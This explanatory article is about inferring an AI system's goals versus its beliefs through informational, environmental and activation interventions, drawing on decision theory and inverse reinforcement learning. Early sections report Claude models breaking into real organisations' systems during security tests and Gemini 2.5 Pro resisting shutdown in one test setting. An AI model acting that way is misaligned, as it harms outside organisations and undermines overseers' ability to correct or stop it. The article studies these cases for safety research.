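# Identifying an AI system's goals through informational and causal interventions

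## Beliefs, goals and two kinds of intervention

Researchers in AI safety often want to know what goals an AI system has. Observing its behavior is rarely enough to tell, because every action depends on both the system's goals and its beliefs. Researchers try to separate goals from beliefs with two kinds of experiment. In an informational intervention, they change the information the system receives and see which of its choices change. In a causal intervention, they change how the world works, or something inside the system, and see whether the system adapts. Both methods use tools from decision theory and the study of causation.

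A system's action may not show whether the system wants the result or is mistaken about what the result will be. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written for mathematicians, gives the example of a pizza drone with a friendly goal and a bad map. The map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. A drone built to cause accidents would land in the same place. Correcting the map fixes the pizza drone's behavior, and it flies to the customer's door. The accident-seeking drone needs a different remedy, because a better map makes it more dangerous by helping it find the highway sooner.

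The question also comes up outside thought experiments. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The test prompts included the false statement that the models had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false belief that these systems were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had backed away from that explanation. Its researchers re-ran the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised its target as a real company, and it attacked much less often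 when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Weakening Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation mostly did not weaken the behaviour, as it should have if the belief were the cause. But unambiguous evidence against the belief did stop the model, so its understanding of the situation had some effect. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and still reports no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task.

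A misunderstanding can also be mistaken for a goal. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test setting in which the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model had resisted being shut down, apparently to preserve itself. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting. This was only one model in one setting, but if the model had a self-preservation goal strong enough to override instructions, it should have kept resisting after the clarification.

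### Beliefs, goals and planners

A belief is what a system takes to be true, and it is usually modelled as a probability distribution over states of the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) count any probabilistic statement that follows from the system's internal model as a belief. An example is the statement that a certain decision has an 80% chance of leading to a certain event. The internal model, also called a world model, represents how the system's actions and other causes produce outcomes.

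Attributing beliefs and goals to an AI system does not require a view on whether software has a mind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a more precise test, under which a system believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. If the system acts the same way in both cases, its behaviour cannot show what it believes. Mythos 5 acted almost the same way in both cases, at least until the evidence became overwhelming.

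A goal is what a system values for its own sake. Mathematically, it is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or a reward function, which scores behaviour as it unfolds. An instrumental goal is something the system pursues only because it believes that doing so serves a goal. For example, a drone may seek out a charging station because it expects a long flight, and if it is told that the flight is short, it stops seeking one. Google DeepMind interpreted Gemini's resistance to shutdown as instrumental, a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task.

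A policy is the rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, for every possible input. Experimenters see a policy only at the inputs they try. A planner is the procedure that uses the system's beliefs to turn a goal into a policy. The definition allows a planner to be rational, lazy or systematically perverse.

The textbook planner maximises expected utility, which means that it weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a drone gives probability 0.9 to the spot below it being the customer's doorstep and 0.1 to its being a road. Landing is worth 10 on a doorstep and −40 on a road, and flying home is worth 0. The expected utility of landing is

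0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

and since 5 beats 0, the drone lands.

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how new evidence should change a belief. Each hypothesis keeps its old probability multiplied by how likely it made the evidence, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Say the drone's camera reports asphalt, which it does over 80% of roads and 10% of doorsteps. The probability of a doorstep becomes

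(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Landing now scores about −13.5, and the drone flies home. Its behaviour has reversed while its goal has stayed exactly where it was.

Now take a drone that assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the spot being the doorstep and mildly likes roads, valuing a landing on one at 3.75. Its expected utility for landing is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.75, which is also 5, so before the camera report it behaves just like the careful drone. If both drones are then told, through a channel they fully trust, that the spot is a road, landing is worth −40 to the careful drone and 3.75 to the road-loving one. The informational intervention thus reveals a difference in goals that their earlier behavior did not, but only if we are right to assume that the drones believe the message. A careful drone that disregarded it would keep landing, and an observer would mistake it for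 a road-loving one.

The problem is milder with animals than with language models, whose beliefs and desires are both in doubt. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets an observer predict the third. Biologists can usually guess an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting, mating), so its actions reveal something about its beliefs.

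### Watching a barometer and pushing its needle

Causal models define interventions precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a model with variables, arrows from each direct cause to its effect, and an equation that gives each effect's value in terms of its direct causes. An experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the model's diagram, this erases the arrows that point into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the operation as do(X = x).

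Take a barometer. Low air pressure pulls the needle down and also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days, that the needle always tracks it, and that storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. Anyone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Anyone who pushes the needle down with a finger has learned nothing about the air, and the probability of a storm is what it was before:

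0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is 0.8 and P(storm | do(needle low)) is 0.31. They differ because the first is the probability of a storm given that the needle is observed to be low, and the second is the probability when someone sets it low.

Not every intervention is a valid test of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match. The needle would still predict storms without causing them, so a sound experiment sets it at random. The entry also notes the placebo effect, where the act of giving patients a drug can help them even if the drug itself does nothing. Tests on language models have a similar problem. When an experimenter rewrites a prompt to change what the model believes, the model may treat the new text as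 an instruction to play a part, as Smith and colleagues point out. Its behaviour then changes for a reason other than a change in belief.

The distinction also matters for how a system reasons about its own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cheryl, who has an occasional potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her likely to eat bananas and to get migraines, but bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. If she treats her choice as evidence about her condition, eating a banana has an expected value of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she abstains. If she treats her choice as an intervention, eating has an expected value of −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she eats. Her beliefs and goal are the same in both calculations, and only the planner differs. Philosophers dispute whether someone who knows she is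 choosing freely should ever treat her choice as evidence, but an observer has to allow for planners that do. Someone who sees Cheryl refuse a banana could conclude that she dislikes bananas, that she thinks they cause migraines, or that she treats her choice as evidence when she should treat it as an intervention.

The interventions described so far only set the values of variables. A mechanism intervention changes the rule by which one variable depends on others. Levine's example is a thermostat that someone has rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. A system that kept the room warm through such rewirings would have to track what its output does. One causal definition of an agent starts from this contrast between systems that adapt to a changed mechanism and systems that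 don't.

### Three places to intervene

The easiest place to intervene is the system's inputs. An informational intervention changes what the system observes or is told and leaves the rest of the world alone. The edited records at Anthropic and the clarified prompt at Google DeepMind are both examples. Formally, this is also a do-operation, performed on the system's observations. When the new evidence is false, the experimenter has in effect pushed a barometer's needle and hopes the system will treat the reading as evidence about the weather. A system that suspects this has good reason to ignore the reading, which is a problem for tests on models that can often tell they are being tested.

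Experimenters can also change how the environment works, so that the same action has a different effect. In practice, this tends to give the agent new information as well. If someone secretly reverses a drone's controls, the drone cannot compensate until it detects where it is going. The theorems that Levine surveys handle this by assuming that the agent learns which change is in force and then responds with a policy.

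The last place to intervene is inside the system. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can overwrite. In activation patching, they replace part of an activation with the value it takes on a different input and measure whether the behaviour changes. In principle, overwriting activations avoids the problem of trust, because an experimenter could write a belief in directly instead of arguing for it. But someone must first find out which activations carry beliefs and which carry goals, and that is most of the original problem. Levine calls inputs and activations the "harder surfaces" for the theory; the theorems in the survey are about changes to the environment.

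### What it takes to identify a goal

A goal is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from differences that researchers declare irrelevant. For example, doubling every number in the drone's utility function and adding 7 changes none of its choices. Levine cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that preferences over gambles, if they meet four consistency conditions, determine a utility function up to this kind of rescaling and shifting. The difference between the careful drone and the road-lover does matter, because it determines where they land once they know the truth.

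Knowing an AI's goal does not necessarily reveal its beliefs, either. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims to maximise good outcomes. They give two world models that agree on everything an observer could record. Under both, treatment 1 has a success rate of 0.6 and treatment 0 has a success rate of 0.4. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a set level. One model now predicts success rates of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, while the other predicts 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Observing the AI before this change, for however long, would not show which treatment it will pick afterwards. Its first choice after the change would show which of the two models it had, provided that it knew about the second drug and was maximising good outcomes.

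How much an intervention can reveal depends on assumptions like these. This is true of causal discovery in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimenters who change one variable at a time can recover the whole causal structure if there are no hidden common causes, but may fail if there are some. For AI systems, the most common assumption is about the planner. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which defines intention mathematically, assumes that the system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and says it is unclear to what extent language models do this. Experimenters cannot drop such assumptions altogether because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world model with a goal. Which interventions, then, make a system's goal identifiable, and what must an experimenter assume about the system's beliefs and planner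 for them to work?

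## Why observed choices fit many pairs of belief and goal

Even a complete record of a system's choices, in every situation it could face, would not be enough to identify its goal, for three reasons. First, a system that expects rain can act exactly like one that thinks rain is less likely but minds it more. Second, an observer can mix probability and value together across everything the system has preferences about without changing any of those preferences. Third, a system that pursues a goal well can act exactly like one that has the opposite goal and terrible judgement. Knowing that the system maximises expected utility removes only the third ambiguity.

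### Belief against stakes

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether to cover its load. If it rains, covering keeps the load dry, and the rain stake is how much the robot values that. If the weather stays dry, covering wastes time, and the dry stake is how much the robot minds. The robot covers its load if

p(rain) × rain stake > p(dry) × dry stake

Robot A gives rain a probability of 0.5, with a rain stake of 3 and a dry stake of 1. Multiplying each probability by its stake gives 1.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, so Robot A covers the load. Robot B gives rain a probability of 0.75, and both its stakes are 1. The products are 0.75 and 0.25, so it also covers the load. Robot B considers rain more likely than Robot A does, but Robot A treats a wet load as three times as bad as a delay, while Robot B treats the two as equally bad.

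An experimenter cannot tell the robots apart by varying the choice. Suppose the experimenter changes the load and the cover so that covering does r times as much good in the rain and d times as much harm in the dry. Robot A then covers when 0.5 × 3r > 0.5 × d, and robot B covers when 0.75 × r > 0.25 × d. Both conditions simplify to 3r > d. A robot that assigned rain a probability of 1%, and had a rain stake of 297 and a dry stake of 1, would follow the same rule. A weather report does not distinguish the robots either, if they all interpret it the same way.

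Paying the robots to report their beliefs fails too. Economists often measure beliefs with a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error. If an agent wants only the highest expected payment, its best report is its true belief. But *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows that this no longer holds when a payment is worth more to the agent in one state of the world than in another. Suppose robot A values payments, like everything else, three times as much when it rains. It then gains more from an accurate forecast on a rainy day, and its best report is 0.75. Robot B's best report is also 0.75, which is its true belief.

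Economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. State-dependence gives an observer a general recipe for producing new explanations of the same choices:

1. Pick a state, and divide all the agent's utilities in that state by some positive number k.
2. Multiply the probability of that state by k.
3. Rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.

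A state contributes its probability times its utility to an action's expected utility, so multiplying the probability by k and dividing the utility by k leaves the contribution unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then divides every expected utility by the same number, which keeps their order. For example, applying k = 3 to rain turns robot A into robot B. The rain stake falls from 3 to 1, and the probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 1.5 before rescaling. Rescaling 1.5 and 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

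The recipe has no natural limit. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) points out that an observer could assign every expected-utility maximiser the same belief, that all states are equally likely, and attribute all differences in their behaviour to their utilities. Even certainty can be reinterpreted, because a robot that is sure it won't rain acts just like one that thinks it might rain but doesn't care what happens if it does. Baccelli adds that an agent's beliefs could even vary with the action it is considering, as long as its utilities vary to cancel this out.

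The observer can learn more about an agent's goals than about its beliefs. The recipe always preserves the agent's ranking of outcomes within a state and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, except in states to which the agent gives zero probability. All the robots above, for example, want the load covered if it rains and uncovered if it doesn't. This is also why a trusted message could distinguish the careful drone from the road-loving one in the earlier example. They disagreed about a single state, since over a road one would rather fly home and the other would rather land. The observer still can't tell how much a system cares about one state compared with another. If a drone takes few precautions against hitting people, it may think a collision very unlikely, or it may not mind one very much.

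### The assumption behind Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument that choices do reveal beliefs. In his 1954 theory, an agent ranks acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. He also proved that the ranking is consistent with only one probability distribution, and that the utility function is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

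The uniqueness depends on Savage's restriction to utility functions that give a consequence the same value in every state. For the two robots, this amounts to assuming that the stakes are equal, so the theory assigns both a belief of 0.75, which is correct for robot B but wrong for robot A.

Savage's axioms don't guarantee that stakes are equal. Two of them, P3 and P4, require the agent's preferences to follow the same pattern in every state, but robot A satisfies both because it prefers more success to less whatever the weather. Tsakas attributes the expectation that the axioms guarantee equal stakes to a confusion between state-independent preferences and state-independent utilities. State-independent preferences mean that some description of the agent with equal stakes fits its choices. State-independent utilities mean that this description is the true one, which no set of choices between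 acts can establish. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are an agent's actual beliefs. Savage acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the game theorist Robert Aumann, writing that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better came along.

Tsakas adapts an example from that correspondence. A woman's husband has a paralysing illness from which he may recover. An insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery, because a 0.9 chance of losing $10,000 then balances a 0.1 chance of gaining $90,000. But she may well get more out of money if he is healthy enough to enjoy it with her. If it would be worth twice as much to her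 in that case, the same indifference implies that she thinks his probability of recovery is 9/11, or about 82%.

The error is harmless if the observer only wants to predict which insurance she will buy, since every version of her makes the same choices there. It matters when someone uses the inferred belief to predict other choices, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer. The error usually matters for people who want to know an AI system's goals, because they want to predict what it will do in situations unlike the ones they have observed.

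### Mixing probability with value

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a different version of expected utility theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. It allows another kind of trade between belief and goal, which Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains for economists. Savage's agents rank acts, while Jeffrey's rank propositions, such as "it rains" or "I cover the load and it rains". Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a value V(X), which is how well the agent expects things to go if X is true. When A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is an average weighted by probability:

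V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Set the scale so that a certainty, a proposition that is true whatever happens, has value 0. Good news then has a positive value and bad news a negative one. Now take any positive number a, and any number c for which cV(X) + 1 is positive for every proposition X, and define

P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + 1)

V′(X) = aV(X) / (cV(X) + 1)

Bolker proved that P′ and V′ represent exactly the same preferences as P and V, and that no other pairs on this scale do.

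The new pair also works. P′ is the sum of P and c times PV, the product of probability and value. Both P and PV add up across mutually exclusive propositions, so P′ does too. A certainty has value 0, so it keeps its probability of 1, and P′ is a proper probability function. The product P′V′ is a times PV, so it also adds up, which means V′ satisfies the averaging formula. V′ is higher whenever V is higher, so the agent ranks all propositions as before.

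Suppose a good world with value 1 and a bad world with value −1 are equally likely, and let a = 1 and c = 0.5. The good world's new probability is 0.5 × 1.5 = 3/4, and the bad world's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. Their new values are 1/1.5 = 2/3 and −1/0.5 = −2. The new agent expects the good world, but would find the bad one twice as bad as the original agent would. Setting c to −0.5 instead produces a pessimist, which gives the good world a probability of only 1/4 but values it at 2. All three agents would welcome the news that the good world is real and dislike the news that the bad one is. They still agree after receiving evidence, because learning a fact only restricts their attention to propositions that include it, and they rank those identically.

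This trade is more limited than the one between belief and stakes. An observer could attribute almost any belief about rain to robot A, but here a single number, c, determines the whole distortion. The distortion shifts probability either towards everything the agent likes or towards everything it dislikes, and propositions of equal value keep their relative probabilities.

The transformation can still reverse which of two worlds an agent considers more likely. Suppose the good world has probability 0.4 and value 1.5, and the bad world has probability 0.6 and value −1. With c = 0.5, their probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a proof that two probability functions on an infinite domain must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood. So in Jeffrey's theory, whenever the transformation changes the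 probabilities, it also changes the order of likelihood of at least two propositions.

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, took this to mean that probability and value are on an equal footing. Suppose values are scaled so that all are positive and a certainty has value 1. Probability times value then behaves like a second probability function, and a proposition's value is the second function divided by the first. An observer can mix the two functions without changing any preference, and after that nothing identifies either one as the beliefs.

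The same idea can be shown geometrically. Each proposition is an arrow that extends horizontally by its probability and vertically by its probability times its value. The arrow's slope is then the proposition's value, and joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows. Bolker's transformation tilts and stretches the picture but keeps the arrows in the same order of slope. On this reading, the observer draws the axes, and the agent's preferences do not determine where they go.

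In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai took up Nesov's point and asked why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values the way they do. Dai left open the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution. The choice of division matters to anyone who wants to correct a system's beliefs without changing its values, although one commenter argued that it doesn't matter because it makes no difference to behaviour. Dai's example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones. If the line between belief and value is arbitrary, so is the result of the correction. The evenly balanced agent and the optimist above have the same preferences, but if an AI replaced their beliefs with the truth, which is that the good world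 has a probability of 3/4, only the evenly balanced agent's preferences would change.

The usual reply is that the ambiguity arises because the agent has been asked about too few choices. Suppose someone offers to let a fair coin decide which of the two worlds becomes real. For the balanced agent, the offer is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as leaving things alone. For the optimist, it is worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3, so the optimist turns it down, and this one choice is enough to distinguish the two agents. Broome explains that other versions of expected utility theory determine probabilities more tightly because they require agents to have preferences about gambles like this. Savage's version is one of them, although it also needs the assumption about equal stakes.

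Many of these gambles are impossible. A coin toss cannot determine tomorrow's weather, and an agent that knows this has to imagine that it can. Jeffrey's theory never requires agents to do this, which he considered its main advantage. The transformation also fails if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV + 1 would then be negative for some proposition unless c were 0. But Broome finds it unclear what would make an agent's preferences unlimited in this sense.

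The reply is sound but limited, and it makes this ambiguity less worrying than the one about stakes. An experimenter can easily describe an impossible gamble to a language model, but the answer is informative only if the model accepts the stated odds, which is itself an assumption about its beliefs.

### When the observer assumes rationality

So far the agent has been an expected-utility maximiser. Machine learning researchers often make a similar assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers an agent's goals by searching for a reward function that would explain the agent's actions. If the agent is rational, the remaining ambiguity is fairly mild.

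Some of this ambiguity is trivial. Rescaling or shifting the rewards makes no difference to which choices are best, as with utilities, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour because it makes all policies equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that early algorithms for inferring rewards avoided the zero reward by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

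Reward shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and pay the agent a bonus whenever it moves from a state s to a state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. The agent gains the potential of each state on arriving and loses it on leaving, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. Over a long run, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy, so they can't affect which policy is best.

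For example, suppose a robot must reach a loading dock three steps away, and it gets a bonus of 1 for each step towards the dock and −1 for each step away. Ignoring discounting, it earns 3 in bonuses if it goes straight there. If it steps back first, it loses 1 and then gains 4 on the four steps to the dock, which also totals 3. An observer who sees the robot's route can't tell whether it gets these bonuses. But the reward functions with and without them describe different goals, because only the bonuses reward the robot for getting nearer as such. Without them, being near the dock is only an instrumental goal.

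Observing an agent in enough different environments removes much of the remaining ambiguity if the agent is rational, but real agents make mistakes. A common approach is to assume noisy rationality, where the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so worse choices are rarer. This accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If a robot always fails to detect drizzle, and so never covers its load when it drizzles, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will infer that keeping the load from getting damp isn't one of the robot's goals.

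### Any goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They model an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which includes all the agent's biases and errors of judgement. They also assume that the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing.

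They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. One such planner ignores whatever reward function it receives and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

They then describe three pairs that fit any policy. For example, a robot's policy might be to cover its load under dark clouds and leave it uncovered under a clear sky.

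| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the robot actually does in each state, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the robot actually does, 0 for anything else | It hates everything it does, and always chooses the worst option |
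| Indifferent: outputs the robot's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and acts out of habit |

All three predict the robot's behaviour perfectly, though nobody would offer them as serious accounts of it. The anti-rational pair is an instance of a general trick. For any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward function and replace the planner with one that does the opposite of what the reward calls for. The two reversals cancel, so the policy stays the same. The ambiguity from reward shaping is minor by comparison, because shaped rewards all call for the same behaviour, whereas this trick leaves open whether the agent wants something or its reverse.

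An assistant that tries to serve such an agent cannot guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the reward its policy can expect and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Any reward function might be the true one, so the assistant cannot rule out regret this high.

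### Why simplicity does not pick out the true goal

Scientists often face this problem, since any set of data fits endlessly many theories. They usually prefer the simpler theories, a principle known as Occam's razor. That principle would favor "the robot keeps its load dry and sometimes makes mistakes" only if this explanation were simpler than the strange pairs in the table, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues that it isn't.

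They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program can produce the agent's policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each of the three strange pairs from the policy. For the rational pair, it adds a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise, and a planner that looks for the highest reward. The strange pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, which puts them close to the minimum complexity for any explanation that fits.

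The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and the policy lacks that information. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it was for each person. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures. Psychologists have found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a standard puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy settled what counts as a mistake, there should be less room for disagreement.

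This last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported partly by the observation that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Even if the conjecture is false and the true pair is as simple as the strange ones, simplicity would not favour it over a pair that combines the reversed goal with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given. A program can turn either pair into the other by adding two minus signs, so their complexities are almost equal and the observer still cannot tell a goal from its opposite.

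Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't identify the true pair either. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the true pair in one symbol, but only if they already knew the pair. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the pair with no reward, and limiting the planner alone favours the rational and anti-rational pairs. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an observer could still meet the requirement by using one of them in half of the possible states and another in the rest.

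Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but their construction uses nothing specific to humans, so it applies equally to a neural network's policy. In a traditional chess program, the code that scores positions is separate from the code that searches for moves, so a programmer can read the program's goal from the scoring code. The parts of a trained network are not labelled by function.

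People nevertheless judge each other's goals routinely, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour is roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot have come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let an algorithm infer the rest.

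A game of poker illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been betting as though he has them, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and is convinced by his confidence that he will. The second explanation reverses both her belief and her goal, but the action is the same. An observer could tell which explanation is right by reading the algorithm in Alice's head, if they knew what its variables stood for.

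A simpler test is to let her see Bob's cards. If he does have four tens, the Alice who wants money will fold, and the Alice who wants him to win will call. But the test works only if Alice is rational. An Alice who wanted Bob to win but always chose the worst action for that goal would fold too.

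## Goals as what evidence leaves unchanged

Letting Alice see Bob's cards is one use of a more general test, in which an experimenter gives a system some evidence and lets it respond. The test counts whatever changes about the system as belief and the rest as goal. Seeing four tens changes Alice's estimate of who will win the hand, but not whom she wants to win, so her next move shows whom she wants to win.

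In the language of expected utility, an agent that has seen evidence E gives each action a the score

EU(a | E) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s | E) × U(a, s)

Evidence changes an agent's probabilities P but not its utilities U, as in the example of the careful drone and the camera report. An observer who has watched an agent act on many pieces of evidence can look for a single U that, together with a P that follows Bayes' rule, explains all the behaviour. According to the proposal, that U is the agent's goal.

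The proposal combines the claim that goals don't respond to evidence with the claim that everything that doesn't respond to evidence is a goal. The second claim is much harder to defend, because other parts of a system, such as its planner, usually don't respond to evidence either. The test therefore has to start with an assumption about the planner. It also works only if the system accepts the evidence rather than dismissing it as a mistake or a trick.

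### Shopping lists, fixed tastes and a dog

The idea has a long history in philosophy. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells a story by Elizabeth Anscombe about a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the purchases, the shopper has bought the wrong things, but if the detective's record doesn't match them, the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the record because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the list because the person who has them tries to make the world fit them. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

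The philosopher Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned the metaphor into a claim about what happens to beliefs and desires. When someone has a perception that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring p about. For example, a drone that sees an empty house drops its belief that the customer is at home, but it keeps any desire for her to be there and may circle until she gets back.

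*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes the standard picture in economics and political science, in which an agent's preferences between fully described outcomes never change. The agent's preferences between options, such as two tax policies, change only when it learns more about which outcomes they would lead to. According to *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the economist Gary Becker held that tastes are both fixed and the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour need some other explanation.

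A commenter on Wei Dai's 2009 post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, stated the proposal bluntly: "Values are fixed, while many beliefs vary in response to sensory input." The commenter gave two reasons. Evolution built in a liking for food, sex and warmth because animals that kept pursuing them left more descendants. And any agent has reason to protect its values, since almost any change to them is a loss by the standards of its current values.

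Another commenter offered the counterexample of a dog that barks less after someone pokes it with a hot poker for barking, and argued that the dog now values barking less. The defender of fixed values replied that the dog values freedom from pain just as it did before, and has learned that barking leads to pain. The commenter answered that the only change in the dog's brain may be weaker connections to whatever triggers barking, which fits both descriptions. The defender finally replied that anyone whose way of separating values from beliefs makes the values change often has separated them incorrectly.

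That reply protects the proposal by making it true by definition. If a value that changes was never really a value, no observation could show that goals respond to evidence. The dog's case is easier because someone could test it by giving the dog a painkiller and letting it find out that pokers no longer hurt. If it promptly starts barking again, its silence depended on a belief about pain, but if it stays quiet, the poker changed something other than that belief.

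### Evidence that does not get through

Sobel and Copp mainly object to the role of perception in Smith's definition. On a hot day, drivers often see what look like puddles on the road ahead. An experienced driver has a perception of a wet road but no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. So a perception that p is false removes the belief that p only if the person takes the perception to be accurate.

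The definition could require the agent to take the perception to be accurate, but doing so is itself a belief, so the definition would rely on the difference between belief and desire that it is meant to explain. Calling the perception "evidence" creates the same problem, because judging that something is evidence is also a belief. If the perception is only an appearance, the definition gives the wrong result for the driver.

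An experimenter can tolerate some circularity. Sobel and Copp mention that the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone was untroubled by the problem because he didn't read Smith as trying to define belief from scratch, and people who test AI systems aren't trying to do that either. But they need to know whether a system believed what they showed it. Claude Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when it was given clearer signs that its targets were real. This may be because the model's belief had little effect on its behaviour, or because the signs barely changed what it believed.

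One way to check whether a system believed a message is to look at a second choice that depends on the same belief but not on the disputed goal. If a drone is told that it is over a road and switches on its traffic warning lights, it probably believed the message, and its decision about landing is then evidence about its goals. This works only if a single belief controls both choices, and a system could keep one estimate for its lights and another for its landings.

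### Goals that evidence moves

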